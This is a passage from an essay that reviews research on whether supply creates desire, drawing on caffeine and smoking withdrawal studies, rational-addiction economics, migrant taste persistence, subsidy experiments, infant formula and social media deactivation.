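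Some studies that found no withdrawal may also have used poor comparison groups. Rogers and colleagues note that the supposed non-consumers in one of these studies had an average of 0.36 micrograms of caffeine per millilitre of saliva, compared with 0.019 for the light users in their own study. If people in the comparison group are also going without their usual caffeine, coffee drinkers in withdrawal will look normal beside them.

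These replies seem fair, but the one about second doses could explain away almost any result, because a defender can always say that a little withdrawal remained. It would be more informative to compare regular users, at any dose, with non-users and former users on placebo. According to Rogers's review, no dose makes regular users more alert than either group.

The most awkward result for Rogers may come from a much smaller study. Addicott and Laurienti (2009), in *A comparison of the effects of caffeine following abstinence*, tested 17 coffee drinkers on four days each, two after 30 hours without caffeine and two after normal use. In each state, participants took a capsule with 250 mg of caffeine on one day and a placebo on the other. Caffeine improved their mood and their speed in a simple choice task only when they had been going without it, which fits withdrawal relief well.

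But caffeine also helped in a test of selective attention, whichever state they were in. The participants had to say which way an arrow pointed while ignoring the arrows on either side of it. Caffeine made them faster when the other arrows pointed the opposite way, but not when all the arrows agreed. If it had only made their fingers quicker, it should have helped equally with both. So perhaps caffeine does improve some mental abilities a little. The study had only seventeen participants, though, and no non-users or former users to compare them with. Addicott and Laurienti also chose people who expected to feel tired or get a headache without caffeine, and these people knew when they had gone without it, so expectation may have lowered their mood on those days.

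### People who say they need coffee

Rogers's comparison would be misleading if people who are naturally sleepy in the morning are more likely to take up coffee. They would be sleepier than non-users on a morning without coffee even if coffee had done nothing to them. To avoid this problem, a 1995 study by Richardson, Rogers and others randomly assigned coffee drinkers to give up coffee for a long period or only overnight. In the morning, those who had stopped overnight were drowsier than people who hardly used caffeine, but the long-term abstainers were not. This is the best evidence that withdrawal causes the sleepiness, because people didn't choose which group they were in. Sigmon and colleagues later found the same pattern for tiredness in the afternoon.

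A recent study shows what can go wrong when they do. For *Should Coffee Consumers Not Have Their Habitual Morning Coffee*, Pitsikas, Nguyen and Blokland (2026) recruited 30 students at Maastricht University with an advertisement asking "Do you need coffee in the morning?" and 25 others with one asking for people who don't drink it in the morning. They tested the coffee drinkers twice, once after their usual coffee and once after about 14 hours without any, and tested the others once. In the simple task, the students lifted a finger when a light came on. In the choice task, they pressed the button under whichever light came on, and in the incompatible task, the button on the opposite side. The table gives average reaction times in milliseconds.

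| Task | Not regular drinkers | Coffee drinkers without coffee | Coffee drinkers after coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 122.8 | 116.2 | 103.1 |
| Choice | 134.2 | 194.6 | 167.7 |
| Incompatible | 161.7 | 208.3 | 181.0 |

The coffee drinkers were slower across the three tasks combined when they went without their coffee, but the researchers found no significant effect on their accuracy, memory or ability to ignore distracting words. The comparison is sound because the researchers tested the same people with and without coffee, in random order, although the participants knew which condition they were in.

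The comparison with the other students is much harder to interpret, and the simplest explanation for the differences is that the two advertisements attracted different people. If coffee only reversed withdrawal, the coffee drinkers should have matched the non-drinkers after their usual cups, but they took 33.5 ms longer in the choice task. Taken literally, this would suggest that the habit had made them slower overall. But they were faster than the non-drinkers in the simple task even without coffee, which by the same reasoning would suggest that the habit had also helped them. Most of these differences weren't significant on their own. Pitsikas and colleagues also didn't ask about tea or energy drinks, or check anyone's saliva.

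Even a perfect trial of giving up coffee would not show whether people who quit after ten years differ from how they would have been had they never started. To find out, researchers would have to persuade some non-drinkers to drink coffee for long enough to form a habit, and keep others away from it.

### Do cigarettes relieve stress?

Many smokers say that a cigarette calms them down, and they may be right about the feeling but wrong about what causes it. Taylor, McNeill and Aveyard (2015), in *Does deterioration in mental health after smoking cessation predict relapse to smoking?*, set out what psychologists call the misattribution hypothesis. It goes roughly like this:

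1. Regular smoking leads to repeated withdrawal, which makes people restless, irritable, anxious and low.
2. These symptoms feel much like ordinary stress or a mental health problem.
3. A cigarette reliably relieves them.
4. So smokers conclude that cigarettes help with stress, when without smoking they wouldn't have had these symptoms at all.

Taylor and Treur (2022) say in *An application of the stress-diathesis model* that symptoms return about 20 minutes after a cigarette, when the level of nicotine in the blood falls. Someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day therefore has twenty experiences a day that seem to show that smoking works.

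The main rival is the self-medication hypothesis that smoking relieves distress people would have had anyway. If it is right, former smokers should feel worse once withdrawal is over, whereas they should feel better if the relief was misattributed.

People who quit smoking feel better on average. Cochrane's *Does stopping smoking improve mental health?* reviewed 102 studies of more than 169,500 people, and counted only changes measured at least six weeks after the study began. Those who quit improved more than those who went on smoking, by 0.28 standard deviations in anxiety, 0.30 in depression and 0.19 in stress. A difference of 0.3 means that roughly 62 per cent of continuing smokers improved less than the average quitter.

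Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as low for anxiety and very low for depression, mainly because people decide for themselves whether to quit, and only some succeed. A man who gets a better job may find it easier to stop smoking and also feel happier, without either causing the other. Taylor and Treur's point that quitting seems to help as much as antidepressants deserves little weight, because the antidepressant figures come from randomised trials and nearly all the quitting figures don't.

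Wu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Smoking Cessation and Changes in Anxiety and Depression in Adults*, tried to deal with this by adjusting for differences in age, nicotine dependence, psychiatric history and other factors among 4,260 American smokers in a trial of medicines for quitting. Among the 3,200 people with complete data, the 469 who had stopped smoking scored 0.40 points lower for anxiety and 0.47 lower for depression after 24 weeks than those who hadn't, on scales from 0 to 21. These differences are very small. Anxiety also fell by about two points among people who went on smoking, so most of the improvement was unrelated to quitting.

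Wu and colleagues also compared people by whether the trial had randomly given them a medicine or a placebo. The medicines helped people quit, so if quitting improves mood, the medicine group should be in a slightly better mood on average. Job prospects couldn't explain that difference, because the treatment was assigned at random. But about 13 per cent of people on a medicine quit, against 7 per cent on placebo, so only about 6 in every 100 quit because of the medicine. If quitting lowers anxiety by 0.4 points, the medicine group's average would fall by only 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 points, which is far too little to detect. The estimates went in the opposite direction, with quitting appearing to raise anxiety by 1.60 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.01 to a rise of 4.22, so this analysis isn't evidence either way.

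Comparing people who all tried to quit smoking also helps. *What if I fail?* (Crabb, Allen and Taylor, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and found that depression improved by 0.21 standard deviations more, and anxiety by 0.22 more, in those who succeeded than in those who failed. In nearly all the studies with usable figures, people who failed were no more depressed afterwards than before, and often less. They were smoking again, so an end to withdrawal can't explain why they felt better. Perhaps they joined the studies at a bad time in their lives, or benefited from the support they got.

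Another worry is that people who feel worse without cigarettes go back to smoking, so researchers count only the happier ones as quitters. Taylor and colleagues checked this with 78 people who had stopped smoking by the fourth month of a trial. Those whose mental health had worsened since the start were no more likely to be smoking again at twelve months. But the sample excluded anyone who felt terrible and started smoking again before the fourth month. Individual results also varied widely around the average improvement, and about half of those who stayed off cigarettes all year had worse mental health at four months than when they smoked.

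Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that teenagers with mental health problems are more likely to take up smoking than their healthier peers. Part of a smoker's anxiety may therefore be a need that existed before smoking rather than one that smoking created, though this doesn't show that cigarettes help. In randomised experiments, nicotine also briefly improves memory and attention, which Taylor and Treur think may matter particularly to people with schizophrenia or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

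Researchers have used genetics to test whether smoking harms mental health or mental illness leads people to smoke. Some genetic variants affect how likely people are to smoke. Because people inherit these variants roughly at random, researchers can treat them a little like assignment in a trial. If smoking harms mental health, people with variants that promote smoking should have more mental illness. In 2015, Taylor and colleagues cited a genetic study suggesting that smoking may not worsen mental health. In 2022, Taylor and Treur cited studies suggesting that it contributes to depression, bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. For depression and schizophrenia, these studies also found weaker evidence that the illness leads to smoking. The method assumes that the variants affect mental health only through smoking, which is hard to guarantee for genes that act on the brain.

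I think the misattribution hypothesis probably explains much of the calm that smokers feel, and the self-medication hypothesis may also be right about some smokers. The psychologist Gemma Taylor is an author of all five of these publications, including the Cochrane review, so they aren't independent of one another. Taylor and Treur mention one experiment that randomly assigned smokers to stop or continue. Its results after three months were similar to those of the other studies, but more people had dropped out of the group told to stop.

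### Regret as evidence about endorsement

Smokers' own opinions of their habit are easier to obtain. *Mental health, smoking and poverty* (Salt and Osborne, 2020) reports that most smokers want to quit and that 71 per cent wish they had never started. Salt and Osborne worked for the campaigning charity Action on Smoking and Health and took the figure from another source, so it deserves some caution.

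A smoker's wish that she had never started is close to the never-exposed comparison, except that she makes the comparison herself. The figure is also evidence against Arrington's use of repeat purchases as a sign of endorsement, since most smokers regret having started but keep buying cigarettes.

But regret about starting isn't quite the same as rejecting the desire. A woman who wishes she had never smoked may be thinking of her lungs or the money, and might be happy to go on wanting cigarettes if they were free and harmless. Someone would have to ask her to find out. Of the 29 per cent who don't regret starting or aren't sure, some may be willing addicts. Others may think that cigarettes help them cope, in which case their approval would depend on the mistake that the misattribution hypothesis describes.

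### Wanting without liking

People go back to drugs long after withdrawal has passed, so withdrawal doesn't fully explain how supply affects desire. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has spent decades showing that the brain can produce wanting without pleasure or relief. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge uses these reactions to estimate how much a rat likes a taste, separately from how hard it works to get it.

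In 2000 Cindy Wyvell and Berridge trained rats to press a lever for sugar and taught them that a signal meant sugar was coming. They then injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a small part of the brain called the nucleus accumbens. When the signal came on, the drugged rats pressed far more than usual, even though pressing no longer produced sugar. But when they tasted sugar, they showed no more signs of pleasure than before.

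In 2013 Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson, who developed the theory of sensitization with Berridge) and Berridge taught rats that whenever one lever appeared, a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea would follow. The rats hated the water and learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats' bodies respond as if they were badly short of salt. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. They could not have learned to want this salt from past pleasure or relief, because it had never given them either.

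Results from rats may not apply to people, and the best human parallel is the small group of cocaine users who kept pressing a button they had called worthless. Still, the rat experiments are a good reason to measure wanting separately. Most of the caffeine and smoking studies measured mood or performance. The Maastricht students did rate their craving for coffee, at 3.2 out of 5 without it and 1.6 after it, but a craving that fades after a cup might reflect withdrawal, habit or a taste for coffee.

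### Salt and sugar

Diet trials suggest that satisfying a desire strengthens it for some tastes but not for others.

With salt, supply does seem to shape what people prefer. In 1982 Mary Bertino, Gary Beauchamp and Karl Engelman reported on young adults who had kept to a low-salt diet for five months. They came to prefer less salt in soup and crackers, while a comparison group on its usual diet didn't. In a later experiment by the same researchers, people who added extra salt to their food came to prefer saltier food, while people who swallowed the extra salt in tablets didn't. So preference seems to depend on how much salt people are used to tasting rather than how much is in their bodies.

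Salt is a fairly mild case of preference construction. A company that sells very salty soup may help create customers who find other soup bland. But the preference fades within weeks or months if people eat less salt, and the low-salt eaters enjoyed their crackers with less salt. Few people would call it a loss that their desires adjusted to a smaller supply.

Public health agencies have assumed that sweetness works in the same way, and advise people to eat fewer sweet foods partly so that they will lose their taste for them. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (2025) tested this assumption by randomly assigning people to diets with low, regular or high exposure to sweet tastes for six months. According to a summary on the nutritionist Marion Nestle's blog, the researchers gave 180 healthy adults about half their calories, and 7, 35 or 80 per cent of what they supplied was sweet, from either sugar or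 artificial sweeteners.

The diets changed neither how much people liked sweet tastes nor any of the other outcomes, according to Bournemouth University, where some of the researchers work. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management*, a 2026 review, reports that the researchers served breakfast buffets and secretly weighed what people took. All three groups chose about the same proportion of sweet foods and ate about the same amount in total. After the six months, people went back to eating as much sweet food as before, without anyone telling them to.

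Earlier trials had mostly found the same. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight*, a 2023 review, reports that three to six months of less sweet food didn't reduce adults' preference for sweetness. In studies lasting less than a month, eating a lot of sweet food made people like it less, so satisfying a desire can weaken it for a while. After 24 hours of mostly sweet meals, for example, people tended to want savoury snacks the next day.

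So an adult's preference for sweetness seems stable despite large changes in supply, at least for half a year. We can't tell from these trials whether sweet food in childhood helped to form it, since all the participants had been eating sugar for decades. The trials also measured a liking for sweetness in general, which may not change when a more specific desire does. A man who has started wanting a can of cola at three every afternoon might rate sweet drinks exactly as he did before.

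## Purchase records, migration and temporary subsidies

A shop's records could show that the man with the three o'clock cola buys a can nearly every afternoon, but not whether each can makes him want the next one or he just likes cola. For almost any product, people who bought it last week are more likely than others to buy it this week, and this would be true under either explanation.

In *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Heckman (1981) distinguishes two reasons why past behaviour predicts present behaviour. In true state dependence, buying something changes the buyer's preferences, prices or constraints, so an otherwise identical person who hadn't bought it would behave differently later. In spurious state dependence, people differed all along in ways the researcher can't see, and past purchases only show who already had the stronger taste.

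### Two towns with the same records

Heckman explained the problem with urns of red and black balls. A similar, invented example shows how serious the problem can be. A shop starts selling a new snack in two towns of 600 people each.

In the habit town, everyone has a one-half chance of buying the snack in the first week. Those who buy it have a two-thirds chance of buying it again in the second week, and those who don't have a one-third chance. In the taste town, each person has the same chance of buying the snack every week, whether or not they have bought it before. These chances vary from person to person and are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent.

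| Purchases over two weeks | Habit town | Taste town |
|---|---|---|
| Bought in both weeks | 200 | 200 |
| Bought only in the first week | 100 | 100 |
| Bought only in the second week | 100 | 100 |
| Never bought | 200 | 200 |

In the habit town, 600 × ½ × ⅔ = 200 people buy twice. In the taste town, someone whose chance of buying is *p* buys twice with probability *p*². This averages ⅓ when the chances are evenly spread, so 600 × ⅓ = 200 people buy twice there too. Longer records may not distinguish the towns. If people in the habit town who have bought the snack *k* times in *n* weeks always have a (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of buying it the next week, the two towns will produce the same pattern of records however long the records run.

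But suppose the shop gives everyone a free snack in the first week, and eating it has the same effect as buying one. In the second week, 400 people in the habit town buy a snack, up from 300, while the taste town still has 300 buyers. The free snack distinguishes the towns because the shop decided who would eat it.

Real habits are rarely so well disguised, and long records of the same people often do help. Heckman's simplest equation is:

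*d*(*i*, *t*) = *φ*(*i*) + *δ* × (person *i*'s past purchases) + *U*(*i*, *t*)

Here *d* is 1 if person *i* buys at time *t* and 0 otherwise, *φ*(*i*) is that person's own baseline, *δ* is the effect of each past purchase, and *U* is chance. If researchers give everyone the same baseline, they will overestimate *δ*, because keen buyers bought more in the past and also buy more now. Heckman studied married women's employment rather than shopping. He found that past work made present work more likely among women past their childbearing years, but that methods that dealt poorly with differences between the women greatly overstated the effect.

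Personal baselines don't account for tastes that drift for reasons unrelated to past purchases. A man who gets a job near a bakery may buy a lot of pastries for two years and then move on. His purchases one month will predict his purchases the next, even if eating pastries never made him want more of them.

### Stable tastes and consumption capital

Even if researchers proved that past use increases present use, some economists would deny that anyone's tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, including shadow prices, which are not directly observed in markets.

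Stigler and Becker's main example is a man who listens to good music and comes to want more of it. They say he ultimately wants music appreciation, not hours of listening, and produces it from his time and his skill as a listener. Listening builds up this skill, which they call a form of consumption capital. An hour at a concert then gives him more appreciation than it used to. He needs less time for the same amount, so he consumes more appreciation even though his taste for it hasn't changed.

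Heroin works the other way round, because past use makes each dose produce less of the euphoria the user wants. Suppose one dose used to produce 10 units of euphoria but now produces 5. If he settles for 8 units because euphoria now costs more, he needs 1.6 doses. He takes 60 per cent more heroin than before and feels less euphoria, though his underlying taste hasn't changed.

Stigler and Becker admit that their hypothesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. The hypothesis makes little difference to whether a supplier created a desire, but it matters for welfare. If the heroin user's tastes never change, we can judge his life with and without heroin by the same standard. Stigler and Becker say that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented him from using heroin. This follows easily, since he could have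 abstained and chose not to, but the argument doesn't apply to a sixteen-year-old who starts smoking without expecting to become dependent.

They also suggest a way to tell good habits from bad ones using purchases alone. If use grows with exposure, they argue, demand that responds strongly to price suggests a beneficial addiction, such as music, and demand that barely responds suggests a harmful one. This test works only if the rest of the theory is right. Someone who cares deeply about playing the violin may also pay almost anything to continue, and the habit would then count as harmful under the test.

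### The rational addict

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned this idea into a full model. Let *c* be consumption of the addictive good, *y* consumption of everything else, and *S* the stock of past consumption. Leaving out money people spend to change the stock directly, such as on treatment, the main equations are:

utility now: *u*(*t*) = *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)]

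change in the stock: d*S*/d*t* = *c*(*t*) − *δS*(*t*)

lifetime utility: *U* = ∫ e^(−*σt*) *u*[*y*(*t*), *c*(*t*), *S*(*t*)] d*t*

In this model, *δ* is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade, and *σ* is how heavily the person discounts the future. If a woman drinks three cups of coffee a day and half of her stock of past consumption fades each day, the stock settles at 6, where she adds 3 and loses 3 daily. She chooses the lifetime plan with the highest *U* she can afford. The full price of a cup is therefore what she pays plus the value of any harm it will do her later.

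With a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes her worse off at any given level of consumption, which is a form of tolerance. But it can also make one more cup worth more to her. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads them to consume more later. In the simplified version of their model, this happens when:

(*σ* + 2*δ*) × *α*<sub>cS</sub> > −*α*<sub>SS</sub>

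The term *α*<sub>cS</sub> measures how much past consumption increases the value of consuming a bit more now, and −*α*<sub>SS</sub> measures how steeply the harm from adding to the stock rises as the stock grows. Suppose *α*<sub>cS</sub> is 2, −*α*<sub>SS</sub> is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. If *δ* is 0.4, the left side is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is more than 1, so the person is potentially addicted. If *δ* is 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is less than 1, so they aren't. The damage then lasts so long that a far-sighted person holds back. Impatience makes addiction more likely, because people who care little about the future have less reason to hold back.

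A strong addiction can have a tipping point, below which consumption falls to zero and above which it rises to a high level. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, why addicts often have to stop abruptly, and how a divorce or the loss of a job can start an addiction that outlasts the crisis.

The addicts in Becker and Murphy's model plan correctly and stick to their plans unless something unexpected happens. Becker and Murphy therefore assume, rather than discover, that addiction is the best option open to these addicts. Whether this is true of real smokers depends on whether they behave as the model predicts.

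### Addicted to milk

The model's most distinctive prediction is that people respond to the future. A smoker who expects a large price rise next year expects to smoke less then. Part of the appeal of smoking now is that it will make next year's cigarettes more rewarding, so the smoker should start cutting down already. In the simplest case, economists test this with an equation like the following, where *a*, *b*, *d* and *f* are numbers they estimate from the data:

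consumption this year = *a* + (*b* × consumption last year) + (*d* × price this year) + (*f* × consumption next year)

A positive *b* means that higher past consumption goes with higher present consumption. Economists took a positive *f* as a sign that people were planning ahead, and studies of cigarettes often found one.

Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied the same method to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared to be rationally addictive. In the Canadian data, milk seemed more addictive than cigarettes. But a country that drinks a lot of milk this year probably drank a lot last year and will drink a lot next year, whether or not anyone is planning ahead. Auld and Grootendorst also simulated consumers who weren't addicted to anything, and found that the method still tends to detect addiction when consumption is very similar from year to year. The same can happen if even a small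 part of the variation in price is a response to demand. They concluded that this kind of data often can't distinguish rational addiction from consumption that merely changes slowly.

*Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (Dragone and Raggi, 2020) defends the theory but not the usual test. A rational addict's plan must satisfy the standard equation, but many other paths satisfy it too, and on nearly all of those consumption eventually explodes. The paper uses the one stable path to derive another equation, which has next year's price in place of next year's consumption, so the similarity of milk consumption from year to year can't be mistaken for planning. The table gives the paper's estimates from the same Canadian data.

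| Product | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 |

Next year's price had a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes, and Dragone and Raggi conclude that only cigarettes fit the theory. This test is a clear improvement on the old one, but its result for milk is inconclusive. The estimate for next year's milk price is twice the size of the one for cigarettes, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.62. A few decades of national totals can't rule out that milk drinkers respond to future prices, though that would be odd. Persistence also does little to distinguish cigarettes from the other goods, since the first column shows that past consumption predicts present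 consumption nearly as strongly for milk, eggs and oranges as for cigarettes.

Tax rises that a government has passed but not yet introduced give better evidence, because smokers can learn of the new price before anyone pays it. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Kőszegi, 2000) uses monthly data on such taxes in American states. It finds that earlier evidence for rational addiction was very fragile, but that cigarette consumption fell after a state announced a future tax rise, so at least some smokers seem to look ahead.

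Smokers can look ahead without being content with their habit, however. Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, note that Gruber and Kőszegi also modelled smokers whose preferences are inconsistent over time, such as a man who always plans to quit next month and never does. These smokers respond to future prices too, and no sharp test of this sort can distinguish them from Becker and Murphy's rational addicts. Yet the two models have very different implications for welfare. On the rational model, a government should discourage smoking only to the extent that it harms other people. On Gruber and Kőszegi's model, a smoker might also welcome a tax that helps him keep his resolution to quit.

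### What migrants bring with them

People who move to a new region face the same shops, prices and adverts as their new neighbours, so if they still buy different things, the difference probably comes from their past.

American grocery brands suit this approach because their popularity varies widely between places. *The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) examines the two leading brands in each of more than a thousand product categories. On average, a brand's market share differed by 41 percentage points between its strongest and weakest markets, so a brand with half the market in one city might have only 9 per cent in another.

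In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences* (2012), Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow combined grocery purchase records with a survey of where some 38,000 American households had lived. When people moved to a new region, their purchases immediately shifted about 60 per cent of the way from the old region's buying pattern to the new one's. The remaining gap took more than twenty years to halve, and a significant difference persisted even after fifty years.

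Suppose a brand of coffee outsells its main rival 70 to 30 where a woman grew up but trails it 40 to 60 where she now lives, a gap of 30 percentage points in the brand's share. Just after moving, people like her buy the brand about 52 per cent of the time, and more than two decades later they still buy it about 46 per cent of the time. The immediate drop of 18 points reflects the new shops, prices and adverts, and the other 12 points of the gap reflect preferences people brought with them.

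This is strong evidence that where people live shapes their preferences for decades. It would be misleading only if those who moved already differed from the neighbours they left behind in a way that matched the regions' favourite brands. That might be true of a few products, but it is unlikely to be true of hundreds. The study doesn't show exactly what shaped the preferences, though. The woman may have formed a habit by drinking the coffee, or she may have seen years of adverts, or her mother may have bought it. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that tastes last longer in categories with more advertising and in those that other people can see us consume.

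Discovery doesn't explain these preferences very well either. Bronnenberg and Dubé note in their review that consumers routinely fail to tell leading brands apart in blind taste tests, even when they report strong preferences between them. If someone can't taste the difference between two colas, she can hardly have discovered that she prefers the flavour of one. She may still enjoy it more when she sees the label, or stick with the familiar brand because comparing others takes effort. Bronnenberg and Dubé also found that ordinary estimates of brand loyalty are usually too small to explain why the same brands dominate for decades, so several of these mechanisms probably work together.

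The study is about which brand people buy and not whether they want coffee at all, so it doesn't test Galbraith's dependence effect.

In India, familiar tastes can lead people to forgo food they badly need. *The Caloric Costs of Culture* (Atkin, 2013) compared households that had migrated between states to their new neighbours. The migrants got fewer calories for each rupee they spent on food because they kept buying the foods of their home state, even where these were relatively expensive. The worst affected households, where both husband and wife had migrated and their favourite foods were poorly suited to local prices, would have consumed 7 per cent more calories with their neighbours' preferences. Even among impoverished households, the reduction was 5.3 per cent, according to MIT News, or about 106 calories a day for someone who would otherwise eat 2,000.

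Atkin also found that the size of the gap depended on how badly the migrants' tastes matched local prices. Migrants may differ from their neighbours in many ways, such as how physically demanding their work is, but this pattern is hard to explain by differences in work. An earlier version of the study found that the gap did not disappear until two generations after migration.

Atkin (2012), in *Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India*, explains these tastes by habit formation. People come to favour what they ate as children, which was usually whatever grew well nearby and was therefore cheap. Nobody designed these tastes to sell anything. When a region that grows a lot of rice starts selling it elsewhere, the local price goes up for the people who like rice most. Economists who ignore how tastes form will therefore overestimate the short-term benefits of trade for nutrition.

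A migrant family on the edge of malnutrition would probably be better off with a taste for the cheaper grain. But these families could have bought it and didn't, so they evidently got something from the familiar food besides calories. We can't tell from their choices alone whether it was worth the hunger.

### When the free supply ends

Migrants choose to move, but an experimenter can randomly assign a subsidy for a product, then end it and see who still wants the product. This resembles the free snack in the invented towns.

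Pascaline Dupas did this in Kenya with a new type of long-lasting bed net that protects against malaria (*Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, 2014). Households received vouchers for a net at randomly chosen prices, from nothing to 250 shillings (about $3.80). A year later, Dupas offered households another net at 150 shillings, whatever the price on their first voucher.

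Households that had received a large subsidy were more willing to pay for the second net. Free nets could have had the opposite effect. People who had paid nothing might have seen that as the right price and refused to pay more, as the laboratory experiments on anchoring would suggest. They also already had a net, so another should have been worth less to them. Dupas used a statistical model to separate the effect of learning about the net from the effect of the earlier price, and found a large learning effect but no anchoring.

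The model covers learning and anchoring but not habit, and people may simply have got used to sleeping under a net. The best evidence against habit is that people became more willing to buy a net when more of the households around them had received large subsidies. Someone can learn from a neighbour that a net is comfortable and keeps mosquitoes off, but can't get used to sleeping under one without using it. They might still be imitating the neighbour, so this doesn't prove that they learned anything about their own needs, but discovery is the most natural explanation.

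Handwashing with soap is a better place to look for habit, because most people already know it's good for them and still forget. In *Rational Habit Formation* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues gave households in rural West Bengal soap dispensers with hidden sensors that recorded the time of each use. Some households received only the dispenser, some were also monitored and received reports on their use, and some received rewards for daily washing as well. Monitoring and rewards each increased handwashing, and the increase persisted after both ended.

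Persistence alone doesn't distinguish habit from discovery, because families who washed their hands more also had more chances to notice that their children were ill less often. So the researchers borrowed the central idea of the rational addiction model and told some households in advance that monitoring would begin later. These households washed more before the monitoring began, which makes sense if they realised that washing now would make it easier to wash later. A family that only wanted to find out whether soap worked would have had less reason to start early, though it might have wanted some practice.

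Unlike smokers, who rarely set out to become dependent, these families apparently put effort into acquiring a habit, which also hints that they endorsed it. But they may just have wanted a good report, and nobody can tell from the sensors whether they were glad to have the habit once the reports stopped.

Experiments of this type establish that temporary supply can cause a lasting increase in demand, because the researchers decided at random who would receive what. But if a tobacco company gave out free cigarettes at random, it would probably also find that recipients were more willing to pay for them a year later, and the demand data could look just the same as for bed nets. We know that the nets are good for people from evidence about malaria. A 2004 Cochrane review of randomised trials found that insecticide-treated nets reduced child deaths by about 17 per cent compared with no nets.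 Hussam and colleagues likewise weighed and measured the children, and found that those in households with dispensers were healthier than those in a comparison group that never received one.

### When a product removes its alternative

Infant formula can create lasting demand without changing anyone's tastes. A mother makes milk largely in response to how much the baby removes. If the baby fills up on formula, he drinks less from the breast, and the milk left behind slows production. He is then hungrier after the next breastfeed, so his mother gives him more formula. If she stops breastfeeding altogether, her supply dries up within weeks. Some women manage to restart it, but this takes a lot of effort.

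By then the baby needs formula. His mother may not like it any more than she did at first, and she might prefer to breastfeed, but she no longer can. Formula is now like a car in a town that has lost its buses, except that what she has lost is her own milk supply. A mother who never had enough milk buys the same tins every week, but for her formula meets a need that was there from the start.

This makes it hard to measure how much of the demand for formula comes from using it. Caroline Chantry and colleagues (2014) followed first-time mothers who had intended to feed their babies only breast milk. Among those whose babies received formula in hospital, 33 per cent had stopped breastfeeding by day 60, compared with about 11 per cent of the others. The researchers adjusted for differences such as how strongly the mothers intended to breastfeed, but hospitals often give formula because feeding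 is already going badly. This is Heckman's problem again, since some of these mothers would have stopped anyway.

Randomised trials suggest that small, temporary amounts of formula needn't start the cycle, presumably because the babies keep emptying the breast. Valerie Flaherman and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned some of 40 newborns who had lost a lot of weight to get two teaspoons of formula after each breastfeed until their mothers' milk came in. At three months, 79 per cent of these babies were having only breast milk, against 42 per cent of the others. A larger trial in 2018 found no significant difference in breastfeeding after a month. Neither trial tested what happens when a mother replaces half of her feeds for several weeks, where the effect should be much stronger.

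The consequences for health depend heavily on where the mother lives. In a large trial in Belarus, Michael Kramer and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned hospitals to promote breastfeeding or to continue as usual. At three months, 43 per cent of babies in the first group were having only breast milk, compared with 6 per cent in the second. Over the first year, 9 per cent of babies in the first group and 13 per cent in the second had at least one gastrointestinal infection. The random assignment makes this good evidence that breastfeeding protected the babies, although it doesn't isolate the effect of formula from that of other foods.

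The stakes are far higher where mothers have to mix formula with dirty water. Jesse Anttila-Hughes and colleagues (2018) combined Nestlé's company reports with records of 2.48 million births in 46 low- and middle-income countries. They estimated that the availability of formula raised infant mortality by 9.4 deaths per 1,000 births among mothers without clean water (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 15.6), or about 66,000 deaths in 1981. A later version of the paper put the figure for that year at about 212,000. Such a large revision is a reason not to rely on either number, and the estimates could also be biased because Nestlé chose which countries to enter and when. But the harm is plausible, and a mother whose milk had dried up couldn't avoid it just by ceasing to want formula.

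In a country with clean water, the same loss of milk supply may matter much less. A woman who goes back to work and lets her milk dry up then depends on formula, but she may have planned this, and she may be glad that someone else can feed the baby at night.

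## Social media: experiments that remove the product or ask what people would pay

Quitting social media is easier to reverse than stopping breastfeeding, so researchers can pay users to leave for a few weeks and observe the effects. If using an app produced the desire for it, the desire should fade with time away. If the app only relieved that desire, users should be no worse off without it once they have adjusted.

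A desire may also fade, though, because people find that they enjoy their evenings more without the app, in which case they had wanted it partly because they misjudged it. And a desire that use produced may survive a long break, because sensitization can outlast withdrawal or because the user's friends are all still on the app.

### Four weeks without Facebook

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, found that people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm election felt better and used it much less afterwards. The researchers had recruited 2,743 users through adverts on Facebook and asked how much money each would need to stay off it for four weeks. Among the 61 per cent who named less than $102, they randomly offered some people $102 to deactivate and the others nothing. More than 90 per cent of those offered the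 money complied.

Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news. About 80 per cent agreed that the break had been good for them.

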